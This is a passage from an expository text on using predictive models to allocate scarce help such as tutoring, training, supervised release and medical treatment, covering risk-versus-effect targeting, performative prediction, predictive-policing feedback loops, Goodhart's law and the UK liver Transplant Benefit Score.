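Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Information about pupils' schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as the full model did, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. They calculated that choosing pupils by this information alone would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news organisation, that this approach was also much easier to act on. A state can send money or staff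 to a struggling school, whereas a counsellor with a list of names may have nothing to offer those pupils. The calculation depends on help working equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That assumption about treatment effects would be false in the fictional district. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result, without further research, to places whose social and geographic make-up may be very different from Wisconsin's, such as New York City.

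The individual scores also differed by race among pupils at equal risk. White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% of graduating on time did so 80% of the time, as did pupils of other races with a predicted chance of about 60%. A school that worked down the list from the lowest predicted chance would therefore have reached white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

The most encouraging result comes from a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising protocol raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. This is strong evidence that such a programme can work. But the trial tested the protocol as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed and how much the advice did, or whether advisers would have achieved more by choosing students differently.

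### Whether risk and effect go together

Separating risk from benefit takes an experiment in which some people at every level of risk get help and others don't. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from two such experiments at community colleges of the City University of New York. Students had to renew their federal financial aid applications each year, and the colleges wanted them to do so by a priority deadline in June. A random selection of students received extra emails and texts, with tips such as where to find free help with the form. In 2017, with 25,167 students, the messages raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students, they raised it from 38% to 50%.

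Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Because the messages had gone to randomly chosen students, the researchers could compare reminded and unreminded students within any half they chose.

| How the colleges choose the half to remind | Share of the full gain they keep |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of renewing | Less than a third |
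| Lottery | Half |
| Highest predicted chance of renewing | More than two-thirds |
| Largest effect, estimated directly | 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated from the predicted chance of renewing | About 75% |

Choosing the students at highest risk of missing the deadline, which sounds like the natural policy, did much worse than a lottery. Students who were unlikely to renew were also unlikely to do so because of a text message. Some had already left college, and the messages had less effect on them. (The third row follows from the first, because the two halves together make up all the students.)

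The last two rows use different methods. The direct method, called a causal forest, repeatedly splits students into groups that seem to respond differently to reminders, and compares reminded with unreminded students in each group. The other method first predicts each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If that amount is 1.5, a 5% chance of renewing rises to about 7%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to about 97%. So this method ranks students with middling chances of renewing first.

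This cruder method beat the causal forest. Choosing the students most likely to renew also beat it when the colleges could remind many students. The forest's estimates were noisy and tended to exaggerate the differences between students. Athey and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost, which also found that targeting by predicted outcome can work better when estimates of effects are noisy. But the colleges would have needed to know whether to start with the students most or least likely to renew, and they could learn that only from an experiment. The ranking also matters less for reminders than for more expensive help, because reminders are so cheap and so unlikely to do harm that the sensible policy was probably to send them to everyone.

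Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to attend employment services if they were predicted to stay on benefits for a long time. Researchers improved the programme's predictions but found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions would not have made the programme more effective.

Supervised release offers some support for targeting by risk. Cook County, Illinois, once used risk scores to recommend which defendants should go home under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, so ranking by risk within a racial group would have picked out people with relatively large effects. Ranking across groups worked less well, because the effects were larger for white non-Hispanic defendants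 than for others at similar risk. The same scores also informed decisions about jail, where risk and the effect on missed court dates coincide, so a score that is right for one decision can be wrong for the other.

Doctors in intensive care sometimes give the highest-risk patients lower priority, reversing the usual order. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* notes that people generally assume the patients at highest risk gain most from treatment, but that hospitals rationing ventilators look for patients who would die even with one. These cases don't support a general rule that high-risk people benefit either more or less than others. An institution that wants to do the most good has to find out which is true for its own programme.

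### A remedy the model leaves out

In all these comparisons, the form of help is fixed and the only question is who should get it. Ranking defendants for detention can't show that the court would do better with an alternative. Wang and colleagues cite research by Alissa Fishbane and others, who found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances.

In an invented example, 1,000 defendants await trial and 160 would miss court if released. The court's model gives 100 of them a 40% risk of missing court, and jailing those 100 prevents 40 missed appearances. If reminders prevented a quarter of all missed appearances, they would also prevent 40, without jailing anyone. Even a much more accurate model would only help the court choose whom to jail, not whether to use reminders instead.

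People with the same risk score may also need different help. One defendant might miss court because he forgets the date, and another because he can't take time off work. A text message would help only the first. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the Allegheny child protection tool, which may give a family a high score because of abuse or because of poverty. Money could help the poor family, but the score doesn't show which of the two is the reason.

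Wang and colleagues argue that predictive tools can narrow an institution's idea of its purpose, because predictions fit more easily with locking people up than with rehabilitating them. But a court could use a risk model and also send reminders, so the model does harm here only if it takes money or attention that would have gone to the reminders.

### Better predictions or more places

An institution that has settled on a form of help can still choose between improving its model and helping more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare the two. They assume the institution wants to find the worst-off fraction β of a population and can screen a fraction α. The value of its system, V, is the share of the worst-off whom it screens. They measure the quality of its predictions by R², the share of the variation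 in outcomes that the predictions explain. The prediction-access ratio is then

PAR = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

The ratio divides the gain from slightly more places by the gain from slightly better predictions. If adding places would let the institution find four more future dropouts and improving the model would let it find two more, the ratio is 2. The institution should then add the places unless they cost more than twice as much as improving the model.

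Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long people would stay out of work, using those who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on those who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the model identified 28% of the long-term cases, and with places for 25% it identified 56%. To find three-quarters of these cases, the employment service would have had to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

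At this level of accuracy, adding ten percentage points to capacity generally found more of the long-term unemployed than adding ten points to R². The mathematical results also show that if outcomes follow a bell curve, R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, and there are no more places than people in need, a small increase in capacity is worth at least as much as an equal increase in R². The advantage of adding capacity becomes very large when places are scarce.

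Better prediction is worth more in two situations. One is when the institution is choosing almost at random, because even a crude model helps a great deal. In the German data this held as long as there were places for at least 10% of jobseekers. The other is when predictions are already nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need, so that almost every error costs someone a place. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". They compared their model with a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. The share of the worst-off that the tree found was only 1% to 8% lower, so an employment service might do better to use the tree and spend the savings on staff.

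Costs can reverse this advice. Raising R² by ten points may be cheap if the state only has to link two databases, or impossible however much it spends. Adding places usually means paying more salaries every year. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each one would produce large benefits at no overall cost to the government. They call this a "free lunch", but recommend more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. If their estimates are right, an institution should often choose the better model even where the ratio is well above 1.

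The ratio measures how many people a programme finds, not how many it helps, so a programme that did nothing for the worst-off could still score well. It also treats screening someone unnecessarily as harmless, which is reasonable for job advice but not for jail or an investigation of a family.

More accurate predictions can also come too late. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, modelled a planner who learns a little more each year about everyone still in a programme. A pupil with a 50% chance of leaving each year has a 25% chance of still being there after two years, while a pupil with a 10% chance of leaving has an 81% chance. The planner knows more about each remaining pupil, but the pupils who were easiest to identify have left, and the rest are harder to rank. Shirali and colleagues proved that this can make the ranking worse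 overall. The case for acting early is stronger when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

### When the worst-off come first

A school district might accept all this and still rank pupils by risk because it wants to help those who are worst off, even if the same money would prevent more dropouts elsewhere. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that employment agencies often have this goal. Liu and colleagues agree that there can be strong moral reasons for it, but they want institutions to defend the choice on those grounds instead of presenting it as efficient.

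In the fictional district, the choice would mean preventing 2 dropouts instead of 20. To prefer this, the district would have to value preventing a dropout in the first group more than ten times as much as preventing one in the second. Some people might, but concern for the worst-off normally means wanting their lives to go better, and tutoring hardly improves these pupils' prospects. A district that cared most about them would do better to find out what they need, perhaps childcare or paid work that fits around school. The moral argument for putting the worst-off first is much stronger where the help works about equally well for everyone, because doing so then reduces the total benefit only slightly.

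Strict priority also affects how places are divided between groups. Suppose the 100 neediest applicants for housing include 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and the next 100 include 10 from group A and 90 from group B. With 150 homes, the neediest 100 are housed and the next 100 enter a lottery for the remaining 50, so on average 95% of group A and 55% of group B get homes. With 100 homes, the figures are 90% and 10%. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove that such relative gaps can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. An agency may judge that need justifies the gap, but a ranking it found acceptable with many places may not be acceptable with few.

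The practical objection to ranking by effect is that effects are hard to estimate, because nobody sees the same pupil both with and without a tutor. Without an experiment, researchers need ignorability for both outcomes, and *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* calls reliable forecasts of this kind "almost impossible" from non-randomised data. Wang and colleagues add that institutions may wait years for results, and that an effect measured in one place may not hold in another, so a vendor can't sell the same model everywhere. Staff may also ignore the estimates. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely disregarded a tool that suggested the most effective programme for each jobseeker.

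The fictional district could run its own experiment by holding a lottery for the 100 places among the 200 pupils at risk, with 50 places for each group. The true effects on the two groups differ by 18 percentage points, but with so few pupils, chance would typically shift the estimated difference by about 12 points. Four years of lotteries would halve that error, enough to detect a difference this large fairly reliably, but the last of those pupils would not reach their graduation date until seven years after the first lottery.

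## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

While the fictional district waited years for the results of its lotteries, its risk scores would start to affect who graduates. Of the 100 pupils with the highest scores, 60 would leave without a diploma if nobody helped them. If tutors keep 20 of those 60 in school, only 40 will leave. Anyone who then compares the scores with the outcomes will conclude that the model overstated the risk, even though it was right about what would have happened without the tutoring.

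A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Unlike decision dependency, which comes from past decisions, performativity comes from the model's own predictions. But once the institution trains a new model on the results, those predictions have become past decisions too.

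### The person, the population and the records

Some performative effects are limited to the person scored. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts an elevated risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A decision can also change the attributes a later model will use. For example, a defendant who loses a job while in jail will look riskier at the next hearing.

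Other effects spread through a population. If a navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert that a back road is the fastest way home, the back road fills up. A forecast of a severe epidemic may persuade people to stay at home. Borrowers who learn how a credit score works may alter their finances to raise it. When budgets are limited, one person's score can also affect other people. For example, one pupil's higher score can mean that another pupil doesn't get a tutor. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that theorists often assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own score.

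A prediction can also change what gets recorded without changing anyone's behaviour. Once a bank uses its scores to decide who gets a loan, it records repayment only for the people it approves, so its next model learns only from them, a problem known as selective labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) treats this as a separate kind of feedback loop. It needs a separate remedy, because approving a few extra applicants to fill the gaps in the records does not help a borrower whom a high interest rate has pushed into default.

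### When it is good for a prediction to fail

A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts, and a *self-defeating* one helps prevent it. Neither is good or bad in itself. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin point out that people usually hope a high-risk prediction will defeat itself and a low-risk one will come true.

| Prediction | Self-fulfilling | Self-defeating |
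|---|---|---|
| High risk | Unwelcome: doctors expect a patient to die, withdraw treatment, and the patient dies | Welcome: a hospital expects a patient to be back within weeks, arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well |
| Low risk | Welcome: a bank expects repayment and charges a low rate, which the borrower can afford | Unwelcome: a hospital sends home pneumonia patients with asthma, whose past survival depended on intensive care |

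An institution that judges its model by accuracy will misjudge half of the cases in this table. It will count the model as successful when doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies as predicted, and as failing when follow-up care keeps patients out of hospital. The public can make the same mistake. Fybish and Susnjak observe that when restrictions contain a virus, people may conclude that the forecasts were wrong and trust the next ones less.

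Zezulka and Genin consider the self-fulfilling case the more insidious of the two unwelcome ones. If asthma patients started dying at home, doctors would notice that the model had rated them low risk. But when people labelled high risk do badly because nobody helped them, it looks from the records as if nothing could have been done.

Retraining, the usual response when a model's accuracy slips, can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% chance of returning to hospital, follow-up care halves that chance, and the hospital offers it to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The model predicts 40%, the patients get follow-up care, and 20 return. A model retrained on these results predicts 20% for similar patients, so the hospital stops offering them follow-up care and 40 of the next 100 return. The next retrained model predicts 40% again, and the hospital goes on alternating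 between offering and withholding care, though the patients' risk without it never changes.

### Stable models and good models

Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of attributes and outcomes that results when an institution uses the model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

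PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z stands for a person's attributes and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes. Retraining handles only one of these at a time. It takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and finds the best model for them:

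θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. An institution can check stability with the data it has, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

A lending example shows how retraining can settle on a stable but bad model. Suppose 10% of a group of similar borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate and 20% at a higher one, and the bank charges the higher rate when it predicts a risk above 15%. It trains its first model on records from a recession, when 18% defaulted. The model predicts 18%, the bank charges the higher rate, and 20% default. The retrained model predicts 20%, and further retraining doesn't change it. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and the average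 squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the first model had predicted 10%, the bank would have charged the ordinary rate, 10% would have defaulted, and that model would have been stable too, with an error of 0.09. The bad model predicts less accurately and doubles the defaults, but the bank's records contain no sign that a better one exists.

Even the performatively optimal model may not be good for the people concerned. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. An attribute x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is

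P(Y = 1 | x) = ½ + μx + εθx

μ is the real influence of the attribute and ε is the influence of the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and let Y = 1 mean default. If θ = 0, everyone gets the same score and 70% of the riskier group default. Repeated retraining settles at θ ≈ 0.27, where the model predicts that 77% of this group will default, and 77% do. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts that 90% will default, but 80% do.

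The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions, so its scores are not calibrated. It is optimal only in the sense that its average error is lower (0.170 against 0.179). The error is lower because the exaggerated predictions push people towards more extreme outcomes, which are easier to predict. This reduces the default rate in the safer group from 30% to 20% but raises it in the riskier group.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if three conditions hold: the loss is smooth, the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, like a bowl), and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. With a further smoothness condition on the loss, every stable model is also close to an optimal one. The lending example violates the third condition, because moving a prediction from just below 15% to just above it changes the interest rate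 for the whole group. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which an institution can search for the optimal model directly.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later proofs that retraining also converges when people react gradually, when several institutions affect the same population, and when the effect depends only on a model's outputs, an assumption that suits neural networks better. The guarantees are weaker for losses that are not convex. Other researchers have proved that retraining is suboptimal even in some simple settings, and found that a model that is fair in training can become unfair in use. Fybish and Susnjak report that a stable model can have the highest possible performative risk.

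There is much less evidence from real institutions. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording the effects of each. Collecting such data could be slow, expensive or unethical. They count the study of Wisconsin's dropout scores among the few with real data on how predictions affect outcomes. The wait for outcomes also limits the practical value of the convergence proofs. A bank that needs three years to see who defaults would take 30 years to retrain ten times, and by then the economy would have changed for other reasons.

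### How withholding treatment can make a model look better

Many hospitals would install a prediction model and then monitor its accuracy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can pass such monitoring while harming patients. Their main example is hypothetical but medically realistic.

1. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less.
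2. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival, on the assumption that the side effects are justifiable for them.
3. Researchers use past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have lower predicted survival.
4. The centre therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours.
5. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.
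6. More of these patients die within six months, as the model predicted, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing tumours.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
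|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only, following the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

Following the model takes away 20 patients' chance of living six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have halved the number of treatments with no loss of life and left the AUC unchanged.

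The harm can occur even when radiotherapy helps both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which a model divides patients into two groups. Before the model is used, either everyone or no one gets the treatment, and afterwards only one group does. They prove that if the treatment helps everyone and goes to the group with the better predicted outcome, the model's AUC stays the same or rises. If everyone used to get the treatment, the patients who lose it are worse off. In their simulations, harmful policies of this kind arose with ordinary treatment effects and sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

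Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The direction of the change in AUC therefore shows whether the policy did harm, but only to someone who knows the earlier policy and which group the model favours.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
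| People with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a bad predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a bad predicted outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A new tutoring scheme for high-risk pupils belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. A school board that dropped the model because its accuracy had declined would end a programme that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment might also contribute to poor results like those Andrew Wong's team reported for Epic's sepsis tool. However, a model that works badly in a new hospital would produce the same pattern.

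Calibration is more informative, up to a point. In the cancer example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to their conclusion, because it can spare patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't extend their lives, which was the cancer centre's original aim.

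Miscalibration may also prompt the centre to retrain the model, which would hide the harm. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy from them. The scores would then be calibrated, the AUC would still be 0.71, and the model would be performatively stable.

Regulators' guidance gives little protection against this. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European medicines agencies recommend monitoring AI tools after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance. Comparing patients' survival before and after deployment would be better, though other changes in care could distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.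 They don't recommend using the change in AUC to judge new models, since its meaning is clear only in their simple setting.

The proofs and simulations show that this harm is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. The kind of policy they describe already exists, though. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Fybish and Susnjak also cite medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions about resuscitation affected patients' survival.

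### Patrols and the crime they record

A well-known feedback loop involves PredPol, which falls outside predictive optimisation because it forecasts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. The loop still matters for individuals because patrols lead to arrests, and courts' risk tools count a defendant's past arrests.

PredPol assumes that each crime temporarily raises the chance of more crime nearby, somewhat as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. It learns only from recorded incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They started with the city's historical crime records and used public health data to build a synthetic population of likely drug users. When patrols followed the predictions and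 the crimes they discovered were added to the data, the algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated true rate of drug crime.

Ensign and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which record more crime.

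If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer should end up dividing the time equally, but the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from all A to all B is equally likely. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the long-run share of patrols in B is 100%, though B has only 52% of the crime.

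This result requires all the data to come from patrols. Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. Their formula gives the following long-run shares when A has 48% of the crime and residents' reports reflect the true rates.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to A |
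|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

With half the weight on reports, the distortion almost disappears. The loop should therefore be strong for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and weak for burglary, which victims tend to report. But residents who distrust the police may report less, which would bias the reports too. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, sending police to an area because of a prediction may make that prediction partly wrong.

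Lum and Isaac's simulation is the evidence Ensign and colleagues cite when they write that researchers have shown the problem "empirically". It started from real police records but simulated the drug users and the later discoveries. The two studies therefore show that the loop can occur, but they don't measure how large it is in any city. Measuring that would require estimates of crime that don't depend on where police patrol, such as victim surveys, from before and after a department adopted the software.

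Ensign and colleagues suspect that selective labels create similar loops in tools that predict reoffending, and they note that hiring tools also get feedback only on the people a firm hires.

### Predictions that come true and predictions that steer

Zezulka and Genin ask what a modeller should do when a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Their main example, based on a recent case in Austria, is an employment service that predicts each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers use the scores to award a limited number of training places. Policy "hawks" want to train people at moderate risk because they think those at high risk won't benefit. "Doves" want to train those at highest risk because they need it most.

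One response is to anticipate how a prediction will affect the outcome and choose a prediction that will still come true. Suppose an office trains only people whose predicted risk of staying unemployed is between 30% and 50%, and that a group of jobseekers has a 70% risk without training and a 40% risk with it. If the model predicts 70%, the office doesn't train them, and 70% of them stay unemployed. If it predicts 40%, the office trains them, and 40% stay unemployed. Both predictions come true, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the one that helps. Zezulka and Genin object that under this approach, self-defeating predictions count as a problem but self-fulfilling ones cannot.

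Another response is to choose predictions for their consequences. Zezulka and Genin attribute a version of this idea to Miller and colleagues, among others. In an invented example, modellers want to reduce the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work. They know that caseworkers in Graz favour people at moderate risk for training, so they label more of the city's unemployed women as moderate risk. At first more women get training. Then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that the model underestimates risk, and start reserving training places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men. This undermines the modellers' goal, and the caseworkers no longer believe the scores.

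A more open version has the software recommend whom to train, given a stated goal, without the pretence of forecasting. Zezulka and Genin accept that this can work well for anyone who shares the goal. But suppose Harry, a hawk, and Doris, a dove, disagree about a jobseeker called Wallace. Harry's software lists the 100 people whom training would help most, which leaves Wallace out, while Doris's lists the 100 neediest, which includes him. Neither list shows whether training would help Wallace, who might rank 101st by Harry's measure, with almost as much to gain as the person ranked 100th.

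Weighing the consequences of mistakes, as some philosophers of science recommend, doesn't solve the problem either. A self-fulfilling prediction of unemployment comes true, so it isn't a mistake in this sense.

Zezulka and Genin argue that the problem is what the model predicts. "Wallace is at high risk" could mean that he will stay unemployed unless someone helps, or that he will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. An ordinary model instead predicts what will happen if the office treats him as it has usually treated people like him. Zezulka and Genin want modellers to report two counterfactual outcomes, his risk without training, Y(0), and his risk with it, Y(1). If these are 70% and 40%, Harry can see that training would not be wasted on Wallace, and Doris can see that it would lower his risk by 30 percentage points. They can then agree on these facts even if they still disagree about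 who deserves the place.

Zezulka and Genin's earlier study of Swiss data suggests that this is useful in practice. They found that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. Giving priority to people at the highest risk would have narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall long-term unemployment. On these estimates, hawks and doves could have agreed on a policy, but they could not have seen this from ordinary risk scores. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that such agreement won't always be possible, since the people at highest risk don't always benefit most.

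One objection is that the two outcomes are as hard to estimate as any treatment effect. Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz argue that modellers should therefore stick to ordinary forecasts, which are adequate for decisions like taking an umbrella. Zezulka and Genin agree that such cases exist, but leave open how often treating other decisions the same way does harm.

Counterfactual predictions might also be performative. A doctor who reads that a patient will do well in hospital may give the patient less attention, which makes the prediction wrong. Zezulka and Genin consider this unlikely if the person who sees the prediction doesn't provide the treatment, and if nobody shares it carelessly with the person concerned. These conditions may be realistic for a caseworker who sends people to outside courses, but are less so for a school counsellor who reads a pupil's score and then works with that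 pupil. The scale of a programme can matter too. If an employment service trains ten times as many people for the same vacancies, each of them may gain less than originally estimated.

Counterfactual predictions still involve value judgements, because someone has to choose which outcome to predict and which kinds of help to compare. Past data also cover only the kinds of help that people have already tried.

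## How selection, narrow objectives and gaming weaken a proxy

A proxy can also get worse because an institution has started using it to choose people. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of artificial agents). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

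*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four different faults that go by the name of Goodhart's law.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so people with the highest proxy values are less exceptional on the goal | A basketball team picks players on height alone |
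| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | The very tallest people may have medical conditions that make them worse players |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but changing one does not change the other | A family buys books because children in homes with many books do well |
| Adversarial | People manipulate the proxy | An applicant fills a CV with keywords from the job advertisement |

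A score used to make decisions about people can have three separate problems: it can be noisy, it can cover only part of the goal, and people can change what it measures. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law do not include the incomplete score, which can do harm even when every measurement is exact and nobody cheats.

### Choosing people by a noisy score

Suppose the fictional school district scores each pupil's need as S = V + E, where V is the pupil's true need and E is an error unrelated to it. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any high score is error, so a pupil who scores 3 has an expected need of 1.5.

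| Pupils selected | Average score | Average true need | Average if the district knew true need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

The more selective the district is, the more the scores overstate the chosen pupils' need, by 0.99 in the top 20% and 1.88 in the top 1%. But selecting by score achieves about 71% of the possible gain in both cases, so the scores don't become a worse way of choosing pupils.

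*Embedded Agency* says this fault seems the easiest to correct, because a Bayesian adjustment removes it. Here the district would halve every score, which changes nobody's rank. A model fitted to plenty of recorded outcomes already makes this adjustment, so the overstatement mainly affects raw measures such as test marks.

Selection also makes a proxy look worse than it is. Across all pupils, the correlation between score and true need is 0.71. It falls to 0.42 within the top 20% of scores and 0.30 within the top 1%, because the selected pupils have similar scores and most of the differences in their need are unrelated to the score. A college that finds only a weak link between admission scores and grades among its own students can't conclude that the scores were useless for choosing them.

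The correction is harder when errors are larger for one group. Suppose pupils who often change schools have patchier records, so the errors in measuring their needs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, though their true needs have the same distribution as other pupils'. With a cut-off of 3, the district selects 90 of every 1,000 movers and 17 of every 1,000 other pupils, and the chosen movers' average need is less than half that of the other chosen pupils (0.81 against 1.75). Unlike label bias, these errors average zero in both groups, but they still distort who gets a place.

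If the district corrects for this by dividing movers' scores by 5 and other pupils' scores by 2, the distortion reverses. With a cut-off of 1.5 for expected need, the district still selects 17 of every 1,000 other pupils, but fewer than one of every 1,000 movers. The corrected scores are the best estimates possible from the existing records, but they almost never identify a mover in great need, and only better records for movers would fix that.

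Rare but very large errors can make strict selection useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal.

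Suppose a clerical fault adds 10 points to the scores of 50 pupils out of 10,000. If the state selects the top 2,000, those 50 scores have little effect, and the average true need of the selected pupils is 0.97. If it selects the top 50, nearly all of them are pupils with faulty scores, and their average true need is about 0, no better than under a lottery. Checking the most extreme scores by hand would help more here than using a better model.

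### A liver score that stops counting after five years

The UK's system for allocating livers shows what can happen when a score leaves out part of the goal. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and the centres chose patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The national scheme that replaced this ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from the public body that runs the scheme, the score is

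TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, and M1 is their expected survival over the same period on the waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out how the score leads to an offer.

1. A liver from a donor who died by brain-stem criteria goes first to super-urgent patients and a few other priority groups.
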